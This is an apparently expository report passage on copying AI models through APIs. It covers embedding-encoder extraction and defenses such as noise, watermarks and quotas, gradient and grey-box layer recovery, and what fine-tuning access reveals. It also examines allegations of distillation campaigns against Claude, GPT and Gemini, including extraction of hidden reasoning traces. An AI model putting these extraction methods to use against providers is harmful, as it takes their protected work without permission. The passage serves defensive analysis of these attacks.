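Outsiders mostly don't know whether a provider's embedding model is related to its text-generating models. OpenAI doesn't tell customers which model text-embedding-3-large started from. Tamber and colleagues doubt that it was BERT, because the service accepts long texts and returns long vectors, and they suggest a text-generating model as one possibility. If they are right that Cohere's encoder descends from a small public model, copying it reveals nothing about Cohere's text-generating models.

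No experiment supports the claim that vectors carry over the main model's abilities. A vector for "Write a program that sorts these names" places the request near other requests about sorting, but it doesn't contain the program. Tamber and colleagues' copies produce vectors and can't write an answer. None of the experiments described above trained a text-generating model from a service's vectors or tested a copy on writing, coding or reasoning.

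The recovery of OpenAI's output layers relied on log-probabilities and logit bias, so it does not fill this gap. An API that returned the main model's internal state at every token would differ from an embedding service, and a provider would have to assess it separately.

### Adding noise to the vectors

A provider can make copying harder by slightly distorting the vectors, but the distortion affects every customer. Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of distortion on image encoders. Rounding the numbers did not weaken the copy. Setting all but the largest numbers to zero did, as did adding distortions designed to disrupt the copy's training, but only because both methods also made the original encoder less useful.

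In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with random noise. A small fixed amount reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent for honest users and copiers, while a large amount reduced it by 15 to more than 40 percent for both.

They instead varied the noise by customer. Someone building a single application tends to send similar inputs, whose vectors occupy a small part of the possible range, while copying the encoder requires varied inputs. The researchers divided the range into 4,096 regions and counted how many each customer's vectors had reached. Ordinary tasks reached fewer than 30 percent of the regions after 50,000 queries, whereas a broad collection of images reached about 80 percent after 100,000. The noise grew exponentially with this share, and under their settings it was more than 5,000 times as strong at 80 percent as at 30 percent.

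Honest users lost less than 1 percent in accuracy on all four test tasks. In the task of sorting small photographs into ten categories, the accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 queries fell from 68 percent to 12 percent, barely better than guessing. A copy made with 50,000 queries scored 36 percent, so sending more queries made the copy worse. The protection was weaker on pictures of clothing, where the copy made with 100,000 queries still scored 70 percent, down from 89 percent.

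The defense also applied a different mathematical transformation to each account's vectors, so that a copier could not simply pool the vectors from several accounts. Copiers who used several accounts scored at most 40 percent on the photographs. However, the transformations also prevent two honest customers from comparing their vectors directly.

The method probably would not work as well for text search. Dubiński and colleagues tested only image encoders, and their method assumes that honest customers have narrow interests. A company that runs a general search engine might need vectors for millions of web pages on every subject, a collection much like the one Tamber and colleagues used for copying. Attackers have also adapted, and *BESA* (2025) reports a technique that improved the accuracy of copies made from defended encoders by up to 24.63 percent.

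### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognize a copy of its model. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (Shetty, 2025) describes an earlier method called EmbMarker. The provider chooses a secret set of words and shifts the vector of any text that contains them, by an amount that depends on how many appear. A student trained on these vectors learns the shift, and the provider can look for it in a suspected copy's answers.

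Shetty found that copiers could remove the leading watermarks in most of the cases tested, and proposed a replacement in which the provider applies a secret linear transformation to every vector, whatever words the text contains. To check a suspected copy, the provider reverses the transformation on the copy's vectors and compares the results with the original vectors. Detection remained nearly perfect against the attack that had defeated the earlier watermarks.

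A transformation of this kind need not make the vectors much less useful to customers. When Dubiński and colleagues applied a similar one to an image encoder's vectors, without noise, accuracy on the photographs fell from 90.41 to 90.24 percent. That measurement comes from a different defense, though. According to *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026), a watermark must barely distort the vectors, and it must also survive attempts to remove it and rarely lead the provider to accuse an innocent model.

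*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) proposes a way to identify copies without a watermark. An encoder's vectors for its own training data differ statistically from its vectors for new data, and copies inherit the difference. The provider can therefore test a suspected copy by comparing its vectors for the provider's private training data with its vectors for new data. An independently trained encoder would not show the difference.

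Both approaches work only after someone has made the copy, and only if the provider can query it. They are therefore more useful against a competitor that sells access to a copied encoder than against a company that uses one privately.

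## What fine-tuning access gives away

Text, log-probabilities and embeddings all come from a model whose weights stay fixed while the customer uses it. Fine-tuning access lets a customer's data change the weights, but the provider doesn't hand them over. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual form, in which the customer uploads prompts with examples of correct responses and the provider trains the model to respond in the same way.

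### What the customer receives and controls

When an OpenAI fine-tuning job finishes, the customer receives the new model's name and can use it in API requests like any other model's. OpenAI also saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model from partway through training. OpenAI's *List fine-tuning checkpoints* shows that each checkpoint has its own name that the customer can query, along with a step number and measurements of how well it performed.

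The main measurement is the loss, or how badly the model predicts the correct tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) announced that customers could see the loss and accuracy over their entire validation file, a set of examples kept out of training. It also announced a checkpoint for every epoch, or full pass through the training data.

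The customer controls the examples and a few settings. OpenAI lists three settings for supervised jobs: how many examples the model processes before each update, a multiplier for the size of the updates, and the number of epochs.

"Checkpoint" can mean something different elsewhere. The cloud company Nebius lets customers download their checkpoints, according to its *How to fine-tune your custom model*, so those customers have the tuned model's weights. Two services that both advertise fine-tuning with checkpoints can therefore belong in very different access tiers.

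### Why training a model does not reveal its gradients

A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a result would change if each quantity it depends on changed slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which has one entry for every weight being trained. The provider computes this gradient on its own servers and uses it to update the model. The customer sees only the loss, which is a single number.

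The apartment-price model from the section on queries shows how little a customer may learn from an update. It calculates the price as 50 + 3 × area + 10 × rooms. Suppose a customer could fine-tune it on an apartment with an area of 20, three rooms and a correct price of 150. The model predicts 140, so the error is 10. A standard training step multiplies that error by a small number, say 0.001, and then by 1, 20 and 3 to get the increases in the three weights. The weights become 50.01, 3.2 and 10.03, and the prediction rises to 144.1.

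The customer could have predicted this rise of 4.1 without knowing any of the weights, because the error came from an ordinary answer and the 20 and the 3 came from the customer's own example. Fine-tuning has changed the model without revealing anything new about the original 50, 3 and 10.

In a deep network, how the answers change during fine-tuning also depends on the hidden weights, so comparing answers from before and after can reveal something about those weights. But each comparison shows the combined effect of every weight that changed, whereas a gradient would list each weight's effect separately.

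### How much gradients would reveal

Some APIs could return another kind of gradient, which shows how the model's answer changes with its input. For the apartment model, this gradient is (3, 10), because the price rises by 3 for each unit of area and by 10 for each room. One gradient and one ordinary answer are enough to recover the whole model. Without the gradient, it would take three ordinary answers.

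*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied what a company would give away by providing such gradients. The paper was motivated by tools that explain a model's decision by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected it. The simplest of these tools just display the gradient.

The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under the conditions given earlier. The gradient is constant within each region where the network is linear, and at a neuron's boundary it changes by that neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. A single change therefore reveals a whole row of weights, apart from its sign. For h neurons, the number of queries grows as h log h, regardless of the number of inputs. With ordinary answers, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to h times the number of inputs. For a network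 with 784 inputs, gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of very roughly 784.

Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers, with and without gradients. In the table, the digits are handwritten and the photographs come from CIFAR-10.

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries without gradients | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, digits | 1 | 784 | 1,000-fold |
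| Small convolutional network, digits | 10 | 1,000 | 100-fold |
| Small convolutional network, photographs | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, photographs | Not stated | Not stated | 10-fold |

The advantage was smaller for VGG11 and ResNet-18, the most complex networks tested, and it also depended on the copy's design. Gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 network imitated a VGG11 network. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to produce clearer pictures, made practically no difference to the copies.

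These results are a good reason to treat gradient-based explanations as sensitive output. They don't measure the risk of a fine-tuning service, which returns neither kind of gradient. The target models were also tiny compared with a commercial language model, so the reductions are not estimates for a model of that size.

### Recovering a private layer on a public model

The published result closest to extracting a fine-tuned language model concerns a model that is mostly public. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople et al., 2021) considers a company that takes a public encoder such as BERT, adds one private layer to classify texts, and sells access to the result. The API returns a log-probability for every category.

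Anyone can run the public encoder on their own computer and, if the company left it unchanged, calculate exactly which numbers enter the private layer for any text. The layer is linear, so its weights are the unknowns in a set of linear equations, as in the apartment model. The standard version of BERT produces 768 numbers per text, and the layer also adds a constant for each category, so 769 answers are enough in principle.

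This recovers the layer more completely than Carlini and colleagues recovered OpenAI's output layers. They describe part of their method as quite similar, but they could not see the internal states entering the layer, so they recovered it only up to an unknown transformation. With a public encoder, those states are known, and the only thing left unknown is an amount added equally to every category's score.

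Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested classifiers whose encoder stayed unchanged during the private training and others whose encoder was trained too. The table shows their results for the standard version of BERT. They measured agreement between copy and target on test inputs.

| Task | Encoder | Answers used | Target's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two labels | Unchanged | 769 | 75% | 100% |
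| Movie reviews, two labels | Tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| Sentence pairs, three labels | Unchanged | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| Sentence pairs, three labels | Tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |

The copies were perfect when the encoder was unchanged. The requests could be ordinary examples of the task, so a search for strange inputs would not offer much protection. Neither would a rate limit, since a customer of the hypothetical service that allows 500 requests a minute could send 769 in under two minutes.

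However, the targets in those cases were poor. Guessing would score 50 percent on the reviews and about 33 percent on the sentence pairs, so a model with 43 percent accuracy is hardly worth copying. Tuning the encoder made the targets much more accurate and the copies much less faithful, because the public BERT no longer produced the same numbers as the private one. The larger the training updates, the less faithful the copies were. A company that tunes its encoder to get a better classifier therefore also gains some protection against this method.

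It doesn't gain protection from copying in general. On movie reviews, the training-based approach of Krishna and colleagues achieved about 10 percentage points higher agreement, though it used 67,349 answers instead of 1,821. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues combined the two approaches, which improved accuracy by up to 3 points and agreement by up to 4 without further queries.

Public parts of a model don't always help the copier. *Gecko* (2026) tested an image classifier with a public encoder and a private final layer. After 6,400 queries, a copy that could adjust all its weights reached 85.71 percent accuracy, compared with 55.81 percent for one that kept the exact public encoder fixed. The target scored 95.48 percent. This is consistent with the earlier result because these copies were trained on the target's answers, while Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues solved for the layer directly.

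The method works only if the copier has the encoder. A customer who tunes a commercial model such as GPT-4.1 builds on private weights, so outsiders can't calculate what enters the last layer. The result is a warning mainly for companies that build on downloadable models.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that an attacker who recovered a model's output layer before and after fine-tuning could see whether it had changed, and infer something about how a commercial fine-tuning service works. If the layer stayed the same, for example, the service would presumably be training other parts of the model. They raised the idea in a single sentence about future work and did not test it.

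None of these three studies measured extraction through a commercial fine-tuning service. They therefore give no basis for estimating what such extraction would cost, or for assuming that fine-tuning access carries more or less extraction risk than access to log-probabilities.

### Why fine-tuning needs separate conditions

Fine-tuning can weaken the protections a model learned in earlier training, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. This matters for access tiers even if nobody copies the model, because a customer who fine-tunes it gets a different model from the one the provider tested before release. Log-probabilities and embeddings only give the customer more information about the existing model.

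The provider needs to consider what a customer might do with the tuned model as well as what they might learn about the original. Because training happens on its servers, the provider can check the customer's data beforehand and test the tuned model afterward.

A provider can also reserve some kinds of fine-tuning for customers it works with directly. In 2024, OpenAI had a self-service fine-tuning platform and a separate program in which its staff helped organizations tune models with settings and methods that the platform didn't offer. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, used the program to adapt GPT-4 for customer service.

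### Which providers still offer fine-tuning

OpenAI opened its self-service fine-tuning platform in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. In a notice dated May 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was winding the platform down and had closed it to new users. Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, an article on the software company Tessl's blog, that customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days would lose access next. According to an OpenAI email quoted in a customer's post in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, remaining active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027.

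The choice of models was already narrow. In May 2026, a customer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, was available only for o4-mini. OpenAI has said it will not add models during the wind-down, which rules out the GPT-6 family. A list compiled by users in *Deprecation notice* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

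According to OpenAI's notice, existing tuned models will work until the company retires their base models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will leave the API on January 14, 2027. If so, a model tuned on the last permitted day could be usable for little more than a week.

Other companies continued to offer fine-tuning. Microsoft extended it for current customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its Foundry platform and gave new customers a deadline of March 31, 2026. It said it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for those two models from April. In May, Sawers wrote that business customers could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but did not specify which versions.

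OpenAI gave a commercial reason for closing its platform. In the email that Sawers quotes, it told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. As a result, it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI doesn't mention copying or misuse in the quoted passages, so the closure is not evidence that it had found customers extracting its models this way.

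## Copying behavior from text and reasoning traces

A customer who receives only text can still train a student model on it. In a small-scale experiment by Nie and colleagues, a teacher model's written solutions were enough to pass on nearly all of its gains in math and coding. Since early 2026, American AI companies and the US government have accused Chinese companies of using millions of requests to copy the best commercial models in this way.

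Most of the published figures concern Anthropic's Claude. In late 2025 its API did not offer log-probabilities, so anyone copying Claude then could learn only from its text.

### Anthropic's allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and said the companies had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

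| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Why Anthropic named this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for other answers, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive requests | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools; later, Claude's reasoning traces | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
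| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for under 1 percent. But DeepSeek used some of its requests for grading, in which a student model attempts a task, Claude grades the attempt, and the student learns from the grade. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores instead of on examples to imitate. A grade may be only one word long, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to what each company gained.

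Anthropic had "high confidence" in all three attributions and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. It described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. The totals may also be inexact because, according to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

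Anthropic made larger allegations in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time it accused seven China-based labs, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts the alleged activity of the technology company Alibaba at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, from more than 3,500 accounts, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

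That is over nine times the February total for all three companies, from about a seventh as many accounts. If the whole campaign used 3,500 accounts, each averaged about 43,000 exchanges, compared with fewer than 700 in the earlier campaigns. The news feed ClawBeat, in its summary *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), names Zhipu and Xiaomi among the other labs and reports that Alibaba targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

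### Allegations by Google, OpenAI and the US government

Google also complained in February 2026 that one campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed unnamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. Anthropic gave a higher figure for DeepSeek alone.

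In the same week, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees and that the memo also mentioned other Chinese model providers and university laboratories.

OpenAI described one campaign on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators targeted what OpenAI calls protected reasoning, the full reasoning traces that it withholds from customers. They obtained this reasoning by interacting with the models, without breaking its encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that allowed this.

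*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity at the start of July. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By July 28, when it stopped the campaign, the number of users had reached 15,000. These numbers are much smaller than Anthropic's, but the operators were after material that OpenAI does not sell.

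OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. When asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons".

The US government's accusations are broader. According to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, the White House alleged in an April warning that China was using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI alleged in a joint advisory on distillation (2026) that six named Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

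The agencies went further than Anthropic had in February by saying which American models had helped to train which Chinese ones.

| Company | Period | Alleged sources | Model that benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | GPT-4o | Kimi K2 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
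| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | The Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Several Claude and GPT-5 models | Step 4 |

The agencies allege that the sixth company, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic separately accused Z.AI of copying American models' cybersecurity abilities.

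### Why learning theory cannot interpret the counts

Zhao and Zhu's rates for hard labels seem to offer a way to find out whether 16 million exchanges are enough to copy a model like Claude. In the earlier example with 100 inputs and 1,000 labels, the student needed about a billion answers. If replies averaged 500 tokens (an invented figure), 16 million exchanges would contain 8 billion hard labels, about eight times as many.

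But a language model has far more than 100 possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts, and the same formula requires more than 10⁵³ answers for that many inputs. Whether the same traffic is ample or far too little therefore depends on the number of inputs used in the formula.

Neither answer is meaningful, because the formula assumes a student model that starts untrained and learns each prompt separately. The accused companies already had capable models and chose prompts that targeted the skills they wanted.

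The unit is also different, since one exchange might be a one-word grade or a long programming session, and each token in a reply depends on the ones before it. Some exchanges may not end up in a training set. Researchers have to train student models on this kind of text and test them to find out how useful it is.

### What a reasoning trace adds

OpenAI returns summaries of its models' reasoning but withholds the full traces. From a summary, a user might learn that the model found a bug in a date calculation and fixed it. The full trace would also include the wrong guesses, the checks that ruled them out and the order of the model's attempts, all of which a student model could learn to imitate.

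Anthropic's October post offers the closest published measure of how much that extra detail helps. A student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A student trained on summarized traces scored 71.8 percent, which is 8.6 points lower, or 43 fewer problems solved. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems, although results can also vary between training runs.

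These two scores do not show how much either student learned, because that also depends on the score before training. If both students had started at 70 percent, the one trained on summaries would have learned almost nothing, and the one trained on full traces would have gained nearly six times as much. If both had started at 30 percent, the summaries would have produced 83 percent of the gain from full traces, so hiding the traces would have protected much less.

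Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) do report starting scores in *CoT-Proxy*, but for a different teacher and student. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on material that included none of the teacher's full traces. One of their tests was AppWorld, in which a model carries out everyday tasks across simulated phone apps.

| What the student learned from | Tasks completed in AppWorld |
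|---|---|
| No additional training | 7% |
| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model | 18% |
| The same model's actions and short summaries of its reasoning | 35% |
| Visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% |

Training on GPT-5.6 Luna's outputs and summaries raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 3 to 28 percent. OpenAI's API returns both the outputs and the summaries to customers.

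In AppWorld, adding summaries to the actions increased the student's gain from 11 points to 28, so the summaries added more than the actions had alone. A provider that replaces full traces with summaries therefore still reveals a good deal of useful training material. Qwen3-32B, a student with eight times as many parameters, gained slightly more from actions alone, rising from 12 to 25 percent.

These results and Anthropic's do not together show that summaries add 25 points and full traces another 8.6, because the students started from very different levels. A model that solves 3 percent of the problems has much more room to improve than one that solves most of them. Kopiczko and colleagues also could not train on GPT-5.6 Luna's full traces for comparison, since OpenAI hides them.

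OpenAI published its own comparison on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, student models with the same starting model learned from either exact reasoning traces or the summaries and final answers that users see. Those that learned from the exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that this advantage appeared after the students had trained on examples and then had a small amount of reinforcement learning.

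The result agrees with Anthropic's result for a different skill. Both companies sell access to the models in question and have reasons to want the public to see traces as valuable. But the finding is plausible, because a summary leaves out details that a student model could learn from.

Neither comparison shows how many extra summarized answers would make up for a missing trace. If twice as many would be enough, withholding traces would only double a copier's requests, but if no number would be enough, withholding them would limit what the student could learn. The difference matters a great deal for access tiers, and finding out which is true requires scores at more than one training size.

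### How much distillation explains

In its February allegations, Anthropic argued that Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It was responding to people who had concluded from that progress that American export controls on advanced chips were failing, because the labs seemed to be innovating their way around them. The three agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

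*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay in the national security law forum Just Security, reports that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 percent. It also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Copying could explain why the gap is so small.

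The argument holds only if the companies collected American models' outputs, trained on them and gained a lot from it, and if other causes are too weak to explain the progress.

The claim about collection is the best supported of these. Anthropic and OpenAI reported it separately, and Anthropic's industry partners corroborated some of its findings. But some of the traffic may have had another purpose. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also reports that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. A programmer who uses Claude to fix a bug may be breaking Anthropic's rules without distilling anything.

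Evidence that the companies trained on what they collected is more indirect. Anthropic's strongest case is MiniMax, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That looks like an effort to collect training data from the best available model, though programmers also switch quickly to a better tool. The repetitive prompts that Anthropic describes are harder to explain as ordinary use.

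The agencies' statement about DeepSeek cannot be right as written. The advisory lists twelve models as sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but at least eight of them are newer than R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025. V3 came out before R1. The listed sources include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September.

DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. But the advisory dates the extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed. Perhaps someone took a list of every American model that DeepSeek had used and attached it to the company's two most famous products.

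This does not clear DeepSeek, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both available before R1. But it does make the advisory an unreliable guide to which outputs went into which model, and outsiders can't find that out for themselves. A smaller oddity is that the list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so learning from it requires no fraudulent account.

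Experiments show clearly that training on a stronger model's text can help. But the student model in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment began with very low scores, so it had a lot of room to improve. A company whose own model is already close to the best has less to gain from imitation, and the published experiments don't measure how much it would gain. The Just Security essay, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the benefit of any given campaign "is difficult to measure from the outside".

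The scale of the campaigns also doesn't show that distillation is the core of the companies' work, although the agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. Billions of tokens is a modest amount of text for training a language model. Anshumann and colleagues used up to 100 billion for research models with only 300 million parameters. But a small amount of good material late in training can have a large effect, so the volume of text doesn't show whether distillation was important.

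### Other causes of the rivals' progress

The effects of copying are hard to separate from other causes in the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes K3 as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for programming. Training a model of that size also takes computing power, which copied text cannot supply.

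Cognition, which makes programming agents, produced its own model, SWE-2, by giving K3 more reinforcement learning. Cognition's results on four programming tests also include scores for Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of the model K3 was allegedly trained to copy.

| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% |
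| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% |

Reinforcement learning added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on each test, closing most of the gap with Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and overtaking it on Terminal-Bench 2.1. So a company can make progress of this size without imitating a competitor's answers. Even without the extra training, K3 scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, but less than half of Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4. Such uneven results might come from copying some skills and missing others, or from developers concentrating on certain kinds of task.

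Reinforcement learning as an explanation also partly overlaps with copying. The training requires tasks for the model to practice on and a way to grade the results, and Anthropic says that copiers use Claude to produce both. A lab could run reinforcement learning with its own chips and methods, and the result could still depend partly on Claude's grades.

Access to chips is another cause, one that critics of distillation also emphasize. A US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the Just Security essay, which also describes Chinese labs using data centers in other countries. Anthropic argues that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips, and that distillation is therefore a reason to keep export controls. This is reasonable, but it also means that a lab with a strong new model probably had a lot of computing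 power as well as copied text.

The seven-month gap doesn't distinguish between these causes. It is an average since 2023, and according to the advisory, the campaigns began in late 2024. If copying were the main cause of the rivals' progress, the gap should have narrowed after that, but an average over the whole period can't show whether it did. Even if the gap did narrow, something else that changed at the same time could have caused it, such as the spread of reinforcement learning.

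New defenses may provide a better test of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic estimated in October that they had cut the data copiers harvest from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. The argument would gain support if other providers achieve similar reductions and Chinese labs then fall further behind. It would be weakened if the labs keep pace, unless they had already collected enough data or found another model to learn from.

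For now, the evidence fits a more cautious claim than the agencies made. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for Chinese models' rapid progress, and the Brookings Institution wrote that it may partly explain how labs with much less computing power come close to American ones. Anthropic's claim of a "significant part" could also be true. But nobody outside the companies knows how their models would have performed without distillation, which we would need to know to call it the core of their development.

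### Denials and suspicions of lobbying

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on September 9, 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Anthropic and the agencies agree that distillation is often legitimate. But they accuse the companies of doing it without permission, using false accounts, and calling the technique neutral doesn't address that accusation.

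DeepSeek had denied one version of the charge a year earlier, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. The denial covers only one model and one kind of material. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, asked Moonshot about OpenAI's September allegations, but the article includes no reply.

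Some critics think the accusers are mainly trying to influence regulation. In a blog post, CompactAI calls Anthropic's February post a "positioning play" aimed at policymakers, and objects that readers have only Anthropic's word that the accounts were fraudulent or that MiniMax changed targets within a day. Another blog post, Everhem's *Why Anthropic is Whining About Distillation While Secretly Praying it Works*, argues that Anthropic talks about safety instead of lost revenue because it wants regulators to restrict its competitors.

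These are opinion pieces with no inside knowledge, but the complaint about evidence is fair. Anthropic's interest is also open, since it names the three companies in the same post where it argues for export controls that would hold them back. This is a good reason to want independent confirmation, but it isn't evidence that the requests never happened, because a company that had lost valuable data would also want the government to act.

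The American companies collected much of their own training data from the internet without asking the people who wrote it, and The Decoder remarked on the irony of Google and OpenAI complaining about data theft. The Just Security essay treats hypocrisy as an objection that any serious case against distillation has to answer. This objection affects how much sympathy the companies deserve and what the law should protect, but not how well a copied model works.

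## Defenses that raise the cost of copying

Copying a model through its API requires collecting its answers, and a provider can make that harder or more expensive without closing the API. It can put less information into each answer, allow each account fewer answers, charge more per answer, or get better at catching copiers and closing their accounts. Without any defense, a million requests to the hypothetical service in the first section cost $100 and took one account about 33 hours.

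| What the provider changes | Example | What the copier then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information per answer | Each answer is half as useful for training | Two million answers, $200 and 67 hours |
| Answers per account | At most 10,000 | 100 accounts |
| Price per answer | Twice the old price | $200 and 33 hours |
| Risk of losing the account | Accounts last for 1,000 answers on average | About 1,000 accounts |

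A company that can afford to train a language model would hardly notice these increases. To deter it, a defense has to multiply the cost of copying many times while barely changing what honest customers pay. This is difficult because a copier's requests often look like anyone else's.

### Fewer answers per account

Quotas are the simplest defense. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models that work only with their owner's authorization, includes a theorem about how strict a quota must be. To prevent copies with an error of ε or less, the owner must keep the number of authorized answers below

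c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity, δ is a small probability of failure, and c is an unspecified constant. If d is 1,000, c is 1 and the logarithm is small enough to ignore, the quota must be below 10 million answers to prevent copies with an error of 0.01, and below 100,000 to prevent copies with an error of 0.1. A quota that stops precise copies can therefore be far too high to stop rough ones, which may be all that a behavioral copier wants.

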